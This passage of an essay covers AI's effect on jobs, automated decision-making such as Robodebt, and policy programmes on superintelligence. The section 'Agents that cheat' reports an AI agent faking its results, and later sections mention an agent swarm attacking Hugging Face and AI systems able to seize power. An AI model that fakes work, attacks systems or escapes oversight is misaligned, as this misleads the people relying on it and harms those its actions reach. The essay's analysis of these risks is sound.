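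AI is only one possible cause of the decline in white-collar employment. Interest rates also rose, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. The timing casts doubt on AI as the main cause. Employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Output in those industries kept growing while employment fell by 1.9%, which is consistent with either automation or companies cutting excess staff.

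The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) has more direct evidence. Employment trends correlate with AI use in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but not where they use it to assist with them. A general slump in hiring would not obviously produce this difference. Still, as of May, seven of the lab's 12 indicators showed no evidence of economic transformation.

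*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imports, so GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Including the extra consumer spending caused by higher share prices brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

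These numbers measure the effect of building and investing in AI. Furman left out any gains from using it, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are "debatable and not large". Investment could add the same 0.6% even if nobody used what was built, so the estimate is almost no evidence about automation, although people on both sides will probably quote it.

This evidence cannot rule out rapid automation later, because firms in 2026 were still learning to use the models of 2024 and 2025. But it counts heavily against the boldest claim about timing, Suleyman's prediction that AI will completely automate white-collar work by August 2027. For that to happen, nearly all of those 31.9 million jobs would have to become unnecessary in nine months, at firms where executives use AI for an hour and a half a week.

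A recession could speed up automation. Furman says it "terrifies" him that companies might lay people off in a downturn and then use AI instead of rehiring them, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Firms that won't reorganise in good times sometimes do so when forced to. For now, some of the new demand still goes to people. *Work at the Frontier*, by OpenAI and Upwork, found that clients set larger budgets and buy more hours for freelance projects that involve AI.

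### What a decision needs besides a prediction

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 20% chance that a defendant will commit a serious crime if released before trial. Whether the judge should release the defendant depends on how bad the crime would be compared with jailing someone who might be innocent. A judge who thinks the crime would be four times as bad should release the defendant, because the expected harm from release is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 times the harm from detention. A judge who thinks it would be ten times as bad should order detention. Both judges accept the same forecast, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't settle their disagreement.

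The judge also has authority, which the model lacks. A court order binds people because the law gives the judge the power to issue it. Similarly, the AI chief executive that Altman once imagined would need a board to appoint it and a legal system that recognised its signature.

Someone also has to be responsible for what an automated system does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made Air Canada pay. Nobody can fine a chatbot or vote it out of office, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation, which then has a reason to monitor the system.

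Machines can still carry out decisions that people have made in advance. If a legislature fixes the fine for speeding, a camera and a computer can issue it, and hardly anyone minds. German administrative law follows roughly this principle. Since 2017 it has let authorities issue fully automated decisions where a specific law permits this and the case leaves no room for discretion. More capable AI makes that limit harder to maintain, because it can handle cases that call for discretion.

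### Announcements and practice

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would free public procurement from corruption. Diella had been introduced that January as an assistant on the government's website to help people obtain documents. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama himself legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

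A machine that scored every bid by published rules could make bribery harder. But somebody has to write the rules, choose the data and maintain the software, and a corrupt official could seek that job instead. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. To find out whether software now awards Albanian contracts, one would have to check the tender files for who scored the bids and who could overrule the score, because Diella's title of minister doesn't settle the question.

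Companies also exaggerate how much work they have automated. In 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that the drive to cut costs had lowered quality, and the firm began recruiting people again. The assistant kept handling routine requests, so Klarna had automated some of the work, but less than it had claimed.

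Businesses also hand many decisions to software without announcing it. Banks' software blocks suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second, faster than any clerk could. Among the small firms in Goldman's survey that use AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. The owner presumably still decides whether to open a second shop. But 74% of the owners using AI have no formal policy on how employees use it, so many of them couldn't tell how much of the decision the software has already made.

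### Robodebt

Australia automated decisions about individuals on a large scale, with technology much cruder than AI. From 2015 its government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The software divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

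A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half, would owe nothing. But her earnings averaged over the year would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850.

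Officials had used such averages before, but as a starting point for their own enquiries. Robodebt removed most of those enquiries and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The department went from about 20,000 checks a year to about 20,000 a week. By the time of a court settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and heard from families who linked it to suicides.

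Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging method had no basis in the law, but the scheme went ahead because it promised large savings. A modern AI model would probably spot the flaw if asked, but the officials already knew about it. Better software wouldn't have given the scheme legal authority, and it could have written more persuasive letters. Automation made things worse mainly by repeating a bad decision faster than complaints and appeals could correct it.

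### Legal limits, and people who approve everything

The European Union restricts this kind of delegation. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human step in and can contest the outcome.

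The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by hiring someone to click "approve" all day. Courts have not accepted such token human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same year, a Dutch appeal court found that human review was little more than symbolic when Uber dismissed drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud.

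Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Makers must also guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them by up to 16 months.

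It is doubtful that a reviewer can provide this protection. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. These were specialists who knew they were taking part in a study, and officials with a long queue of cases are unlikely to do better. When Poland used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, clerks changed the software's choice in fewer than one case in a hundred.

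Reviewers should rarely overrule an excellent system, so a low rate of overruling doesn't prove that they are careless. When they do overrule it, they may be wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. So a human reviewer can miss the system's errors and add new ones. Lawmakers may still be right to require a reviewer, because a person can be held accountable by being sued or dismissed, but they shouldn't count on review to improve decisions.

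### Agents that cheat

Delegation also requires that the agent actually do the work it appears to have done. GPT-5.5 did not meet this requirement when it faked its picture of the bathroom. Even an agent that cheats on only 1% of its tasks has an 87% chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks.

One bad result in 100 may be a nuisance in code that has to pass further tests, but the same rate across 433,000 welfare decisions, the scale of Robodebt, would affect more than 4,300 people. Cheating is worse than an honest mistake of the same size because the result looks finished. An employer who wants to hand over work therefore has to keep paying for inspection, which is part of the slow tenth.

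### Pressure to delegate

One might conclude that people will simply hold on to important decisions until AI deserves them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they could lose their influence anyway, with no AI rebellion and nobody choosing to give it up. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
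2. As AI does more of this more cheaply, they need people less.
3. Any firm or state that keeps people in charge for their own sake falls behind those that don't.
4. The losses reinforce one another. People with less economic weight, for example, have less say over the laws that might restore it.

Bank lending is an example of the third step. If human approval adds a day to each loan and borrowers go to whichever bank answers first, a bank that keeps human approval loses customers, even if every banker in the country would prefer to keep it. States funded by oil are a fair comparison for the first two steps. They need little tax from their citizens, and many give them little say in government.

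The argument describes a real pressure, but it holds only if AI replaces people almost completely. People keep their bargaining power as long as a tenth of the work is something only they can do, and the 2026 employment figures show that AI is far from replacing them to that extent. Governments can also change what competition rewards. If the law requires every bank to keep the approval, no bank is at a competitive disadvantage for keeping it. This remedy doesn't work between countries, because they have no common legislature, so the argument is strongest for armies and AI development.

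The AI Futures Project expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late, keeping humans in the loop long after they mostly get in the way. For a period, AI systems could be running their own data centres and improving themselves, and so be able to seize power if they wanted to, while problems they could have solved went unsolved because a committee had to approve every step. The Project says it isn't confident of this. It also allows that a handover could be the least bad choice, for instance if two countries close to war trusted AI to enforce a treaty more than they trusted each other.

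The forecast looks more plausible for work than for decisions. Companies already let agents write code that nobody reads closely, although agents sometimes fake their results. The experiments on human review suggest that people will sometimes get in the way of automated decisions. But calling a human decision "too late" assumes that the machine's values are good enough to act on. During a delay that looks wasteful to the AI, people might work out that they want something else.

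Critics of the Project's vocabulary think "handoff" is too vague to test. One asked what it would mean to automate the economy *without* handing over trust or decisions. If every automated economy counts as a handoff, because its machines could in theory all turn on their owners at once, then a handoff is inevitable by definition, and people may wrongly conclude that a reckless one is inevitable too. A prediction that trust will pass to AI in 2028 also can't be proved wrong if nobody has said what would count as passing it. This critic would rather ask how much oversight remains, and whether power is held by one AI system or by many that check one another.

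A member of the Project replied that the ideas are testable in principle but agreed that they should be easier to measure. For decisions, some measures are practical. Poland's clerks left a record of how often they overruled the software. An office could also log how long reviewers spend on each case, or switch the system off for a week to see whether the office can still work. Trust is harder to measure because it concerns what an AI could do but hasn't done, which a log of its past behaviour doesn't contain.

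## Political programmes and what each assumes about AI

Few organisations measure how much they rely on AI, so anyone writing a political programme about it has to make many assumptions. Some of these may soon be written into law. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice.

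A programme can rest on wrong assumptions about when superintelligence will arrive, how much work it will take over or whether people will stay in control of it. Some of its measures would be worth having even then, while others would be useless or harmful.

### Sharing the gains

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on how to spread the wealth that AI creates. It defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", according to GPA's *OpenAI proposes 4-day workweek to tackle AI disruption*. This is a higher standard than outperforming people who work without AI. OpenAI sets no timetable and concedes that nobody knows exactly how the transition will unfold. If progress continues, it expects AI to carry out projects that now take people months, according to the BBC report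 *OpenAI encourages firms to trial four-day weeks to adapt to AI era*.

Its best-known proposal is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in the firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves open where the money would come from. Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain value should give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, as Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

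In September, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion and OpenAI for about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At those valuations, the levy would bring in $85 billion worth of shares a year from the two companies, or about $250 worth per American. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years. That stake would be worth a lot if AI took over most work, but very little if the boom collapsed. A levy on every large company would raise far more, but it would hardly depend on AI.

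The case for taxing capital more heavily is easier to follow. Americans pay for Social Security mainly through taxes on wages. An employee who earns $80,000 brings in about $12,200 a year in payroll taxes, counting the employer's half, and software that replaces the employee brings in none. OpenAI's possible remedies are higher taxes on the capital gains of top earners, on corporate income and on lasting profits from AI, and perhaps a tax on automated labour. It gives no rates. If automation is slow, wages will keep funding Social Security, and the case for these taxes will rest on the usual arguments about fairness.

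OpenAI also wants governments to encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay, with output and service held constant. Hours saved would become a permanently shorter week or paid time off, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. A firm that moves from 40 hours to 32 has to produce 25% more per hour. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, so most firms would fail such a trial today. But a failed trial would do little harm, and a few firms may already have made large enough gains to succeed.

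The most useful idea in the paper is probably a safety net that expands automatically. The government would track AI's effects on jobs and wages in real time, as Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* describes, and would increase unemployment benefits and wage insurance when the figures got bad enough. The scheme would cost almost nothing without a wave of job losses. People who lose their jobs need money whether the cause is automation or a recession, so it matters less that the two are hard to distinguish in the figures.

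Anthropic, too, proposed wage insurance in June, along with capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half, a person whose pay fell from $80,000 to $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year.

Some critics called OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) a cover for "regulatory nihilism", Fortune (2026) reported. They have a point, because the proposals mostly ask governments and other employers to act. Still, a safety net can be good even if the company proposing it has mixed motives. The paper describes its ideas as "early and exploratory", and OpenAI has offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them. People around the company make more extreme assumptions.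 Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030 and that "extreme abundance" would then make efficiency unimportant, according to Fortune (2026).

Musk assumes even more. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would be able to do everything and that people would have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. This requires the full automation of labour, including physical work, and the idea is of no use if the resulting abundance doesn't come. It is also closer to a prediction than a programme, since it specifies neither an amount nor a tax. Paying $100,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults, for example, would cost $27 trillion a year, more than four-fifths of what the US economy now produces. Even in the extreme scenario that Anthropic's economists modelled for 2030, with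 GDP about a third higher than it would be without AI, the payments would take well over half of output.

### How assumptions multiply

A programme that pays people out of an AI boom needs several things to happen in turn. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

- superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030;
- if it does, there is a 40% chance that it rapidly automates work;
- if both happen, there is a 60% chance of a surplus that the state can tax, and that doesn't move abroad or vanish into lower prices.

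The chance that all three conditions hold is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%.

Each of the three sounds plausible, but it is unlikely that all of them are true. A politician who argues for each one separately, and persuades the audience that it is plausible, can leave people far too confident that all three are true.

Multiplying can also give too low an estimate if it ignores other routes to the same result. AI that falls short of superintelligence might still automate work rapidly. If the chance of that is 10% when superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2030, and the chance of a taxable surplus is again 60%, this route adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 3 percentage points, for a total of 15%. The second and third figures also have to be conditional on what comes before them, because multiplying the chance of superintelligence by the chance of rapid automation in general would count the same doubt twice.

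A ban or a safety test assumes much less about AI. Its supporters only have to think that superintelligence by 2030 is possible, because a system that escapes control would be dangerous whether or not insurers had adopted it or it had produced any tax revenue. A measure with greater drawbacks needs a higher probability to justify it. Even a necessary measure may fail, so these programmes also assume that inspectors can recognise a dangerous system and that rivals will cooperate.

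### Slowing down

The least demanding request came in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but did not ask them to do it now. The letter assumes that AI research might become fully automated, and that nobody could build the tools quickly once that happened. If research is never fully automated, governments will have spent some money on ways of inspecting data centres that they may need for other agreements anyway. The proposal's weakness is that somebody would still have to decide when to use the tools.

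Amodei went further in September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that talk of a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two things changed his mind: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

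1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Banks have a precedent in the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in their offices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

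Anthropic committed itself to the first step. The whole plan is meant to gain "even an extra year or two" for research before models become critically capable. It therefore assumes that the next few years are unusually important and that safety researchers can use the time well. If the danger is 20 years away, a year gained now is worth little, but the evaluators would still catch ordinary misconduct.

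In November, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a powerful model or use it internally. Outsiders would test it, evaluators would work inside the company, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

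The 90-day waiting period works better than it first appears to, because it has a larger effect the faster AI develops. It adds only a quarter to the time between generations if each takes a year to build, but doubles that time if AI cuts the year to three months. However fast AI gets, no lab could produce more than about four generations a year. The rule therefore suits policymakers who don't know how fast AI will develop. For a lab five generations away from superintelligence, it would add ten to 15 months, roughly the extra year Amodei asked for.

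But four generations a year could still be far too many. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to testing models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

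Anthropic's lobbying has been more timid than its chief executive's essays. In October it showed members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the model, and the bill would override some state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A month earlier Amodei had been worried about a danger six to 12 months away, which a judge probably would not call imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. By 30 November he was saying that Anthropic wanted to race with as little democratic oversight as possible.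 Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities, and he will soon be able to pursue it in the new Congress.

### A halt in 2029

The AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, Axios reported. Its *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a long scenario, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Instead, the United States and China agree to a halt in 2029, and each can check that the other is complying. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040.

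Plan A delays the AI that could take control but lets less capable AI take most of the jobs, a distinction that other programmes don't make. In the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, compared with nearly half today, with "economic growth roughly doubling every year", according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

People without wages would live on a citizen's dividend. According to a footnote in the scenario, the dividend makes the average person about 200 times richer during the 2030s. Over ten years, that requires growth of about 70% a year, compared with around 3% for the world economy now. An economy that doubled every year for a decade would grow about a thousandfold, so the scenario's doubling presumably doesn't last the whole decade.

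World output is now about $14,000 per person, and a 200-fold increase would raise it to $2.8 million. A government that gave away 1% of that could pay everyone $28,000 a year. If the economy instead grew at 3% a year, 1% of output would be worth about $190 per person by the end of the decade. The dividend therefore depends almost entirely on the growth forecast rather than on the share the government gives away.

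The halt relies on different assumptions, which are political. In reply to the announcement, one reader wrote that the plan requires American leaders to share the Project's view of AI by 2028, including the idea that everything depends on a race with China. The reader also asked why a government that believed this would leave superintelligence to private companies when it could nationalise them. The question is fair, and voters who dislike AI companies might find a takeover easier to support than a treaty.

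The plan's timing is also a problem. In November the Project's forecasters said they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the halt, unless someone deliberately slowed development. If they are right, a deal in 2029 could come too late. If superintelligence is decades away, the two countries would give up some years of progress unnecessarily, although they would at least have learned how to inspect each other's data centres.

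### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would also pause advanced AI development until Congress has passed comprehensive regulation, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Common Dreams reported that Sanders compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who needs to brake and not just slow down.

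According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a summary issued before the bill's introduction defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or one able to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Because this definition includes systems that only match humans, which most people call AGI, the ban would begin well below what Altman or Bostrom call superintelligence. The summary also leaves open which humans and which tasks count, although a pocket calculator already outperforms people at long division and AI now outperforms nearly everyone at mathematics.

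The bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits. This is sensible because a law that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late, and inspectors need something to look for earlier. But the earlier a trait appears, the more often harmless systems have it too. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower list would catch fewer ordinary products but miss more dangerous ones.

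The measures differ in what they assume about when superintelligence will arrive. If it is 50 years away or impossible, a permanent ban on it would not require anyone to stop what they are doing. The pause and the precursor rules would still be a large burden, since they apply to the models of 2026. They make sense only to someone who thinks the danger is fairly near, or so grave that even a small chance of it justifies that burden. The whole bill assumes nothing about jobs, but it does assume that other countries will follow, or that stopping American companies is worthwhile even if they don't.

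In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend, but AI already takes some part in most of Anthropic's research, so the law would have to define how much human direction exempts a project. Trump could veto either bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need around 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

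Other politicians want a strong regulator but not a permanent ban. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. WLRN lists both among the bills introduced in July. Of all these measures, a shutdown switch depends least on a forecast of AI progress, because it is useful even for software that isn't very intelligent.

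### Racing with few rules

The Trump administration's programme began with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for less regulation, more data centres and more exports of American AI. Vance said at the plan's launch, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders", according to Fortune (2025).

A few weeks later David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, explained why he wasn't worried about a sudden superintelligence. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that the leading models performed about equally well, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different things, contrary to the prediction in "Doomer narratives" that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he called the situation "Goldilocks" but allowed that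 it could change.

His observations were accurate, but they showed only that no lab had taken a clear lead by August 2025. Several labs could also start automating their research at about the same time, and would then keep overtaking one another as they all accelerated.

In September 2026 Trump signed an order to rename AI, which speaks of "a new era of Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times reports that the aim was to improve public opinion of a technology that many blame for higher electricity bills and lost jobs. According to MeriTalk, the White House fact sheet says the new name conveys "the true capabilities" of what companies are building. Yet two weeks before signing the order, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The official policy therefore celebrates superintelligence and assumes that it is not especially dangerous.

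Sacks, who left his post as the president's AI czar in March and still advises him, argued in 2025 that regulation was unnecessary because superintelligence wasn't coming. He now argues that regulation is dangerous because superintelligence is coming. In November he warned that Democrats would use a federal AI department to build a censorship regime "infinitely more powerful because we're talking about superintelligence here". He may have meant only "AI", as the president now prefers, and it is reasonable to fear a powerful AI in the hands of a government. But Sacks has opposed regulation under both premises, so his position probably rests on a distrust of regulators that has little to do with when superintelligence might arrive.

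The administration relies on AI companies to police their own safety. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent board to oversee the teams. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that the board is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies kept these promises, but there is no penalty for breaking them.

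In practice the administration has sometimes been heavy-handed. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone's access to them, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. It took nearly three weeks to restore the models. A company might well prefer a predictable safety test to a sudden ban like this.

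In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), so the programme may change again.

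Much of this programme would still work well if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Data centres and power lines would keep their value, and having few rules would let firms adopt AI sooner. The programme depends on companies keeping control of whatever they build, and admitting it when they can't, but not on superintelligence arriving by any particular date.

### An international compact

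On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He said AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the prime minister's office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles.

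The compact assumes very little about dates and nothing about automation. Its difficult assumption is that governments that disagree about the danger will sign the same text and mean the same thing by it. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain itself declined to sign a much vaguer declaration on AI. There are some signs of movement. The White House has since agreed to a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

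"Human oversight" could also be the weakest part of the text. A country could comply by having an official approve whatever a machine recommends, and experiments on human review suggest this would catch few mistakes. Disclosing incidents is more promising. If every country had to report attacks like the one on Hugging Face, others could fix the same fault before their own systems exploited it, whether superintelligence was two years away or 40.

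### The programmes compared

| Programme | Date it assumes | Automation it assumes | Who stays in control | What is still useful if the assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | None; superintelligence is on the way | Enough to shrink taxes on wages | Governments and companies, through safety rules | Automatic safety net, trials of a shorter week |
| Musk's universal high income | None | Full automation of labour | Not specified | Nothing |
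| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | None; automated AI research may come soon | Of AI research only | Governments able to slow development | Inspection tools |
| Amodei's proposals | Critical abilities within a few years | Of AI research | Companies, watched by evaluators and the state | Evaluators and testing; the wait costs little if progress is slow |
| Plan A | 2030, or 2040 with a halt in 2029 | 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s | The US and Chinese governments, by treaty | Ways to verify a deal; not the dividend |
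| Sanders–Casar bill | None; the pause makes sense only if the danger is near or very grave | None | Congress and a new department | The permanent ban costs little; the pause and precursor rules cost a lot |
| Trump administration | None; it uses "superintelligence" for today's AI | None | Companies, by voluntary promise | Data centres, power lines, faster adoption |
| Manchester Compact | Tipping point may be near | None | Humans, by international principle | Reporting of incidents |

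## Earlier programmes that rested on forecasts of automation

People have based policy on forecasts of automation for centuries. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) recounts that Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the knitting machine he invented in 1589 because she expected it to turn her subjects into beggars. More recent cases are easier to judge because the forecasters wrote down what they expected and what they wanted done about it.

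### Technocracy

In 1932, during the Great Depression, a group based at Columbia University announced that machines were making the American economy unworkable. Howard Scott, a self-described engineer who had run a small floor-polish business, led the group, which was measuring industry's energy use. By its figures, as Time reported them, the 1929 wheat crop would have needed six million men with the methods of 1830, but 4,000 with the best equipment could have planted it. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) warned that within a few years too few people would have jobs to support everyone else.

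The technocrats wanted engineers to run the economy. Everyone would work about 12½ hours a week for 20 years, roughly a seventh of the hours in a 45-year career at 40 hours a week. In return, they would get an equal and generous income in tokens representing units of energy. Technocracy clubs may have had a quarter of a million members in early 1933, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*. But Scott never explained how the engineers would take over. In a national broadcast that January, he said that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power", and within two weeks his main colleagues at Columbia had left him.

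*The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) traces the movement's changing predictions of when the economic system would collapse. In late 1932 a sympathetic Vancouver newspaper reported the forecast that the nation would be bankrupt within 18 months unless the distribution of goods changed drastically. Scott later gave 1940 as the latest possible date for the collapse, and in 1935 he brought it forward to 1937. The movement survived the failure of that prediction and was probably largest between 1938 and 1940. Members later explained that the Second World War had saved the old system. By 1948 one of their magazines stated only that the collapse was near, and "just how much longer no man knows". That year some members asked the movement to elect its leaders and publish its accounts, and Scott expelled about 100 people. By the late 1960s perhaps 50 to 70 people a year took part in Vancouver,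 the last active section in Canada.

Adair argues that believing in an imminent transformation tends to discourage people from working for it. If the collapse is coming anyway, there is little to do except prepare. This helps to explain why the movement's plan was vague even though it gave precise dates for the collapse.

The technocrats were right that farms would need far fewer workers, but most of those workers found other jobs. Hardly any of the programme survived, because few people saw a reason to replace money with energy tokens unless money was about to fail.

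### The automation scare of the 1960s

On 22 March 1964 a group of activists, professors and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group argued that such machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour, so people could no longer depend on jobs for their incomes. It asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

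Contrary to the forecasts, unemployment fell from about 5% in August 1964, when Johnson signed a law creating a commission on automation, to 3.8% in February 1966, when the commission reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The commission's members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson.

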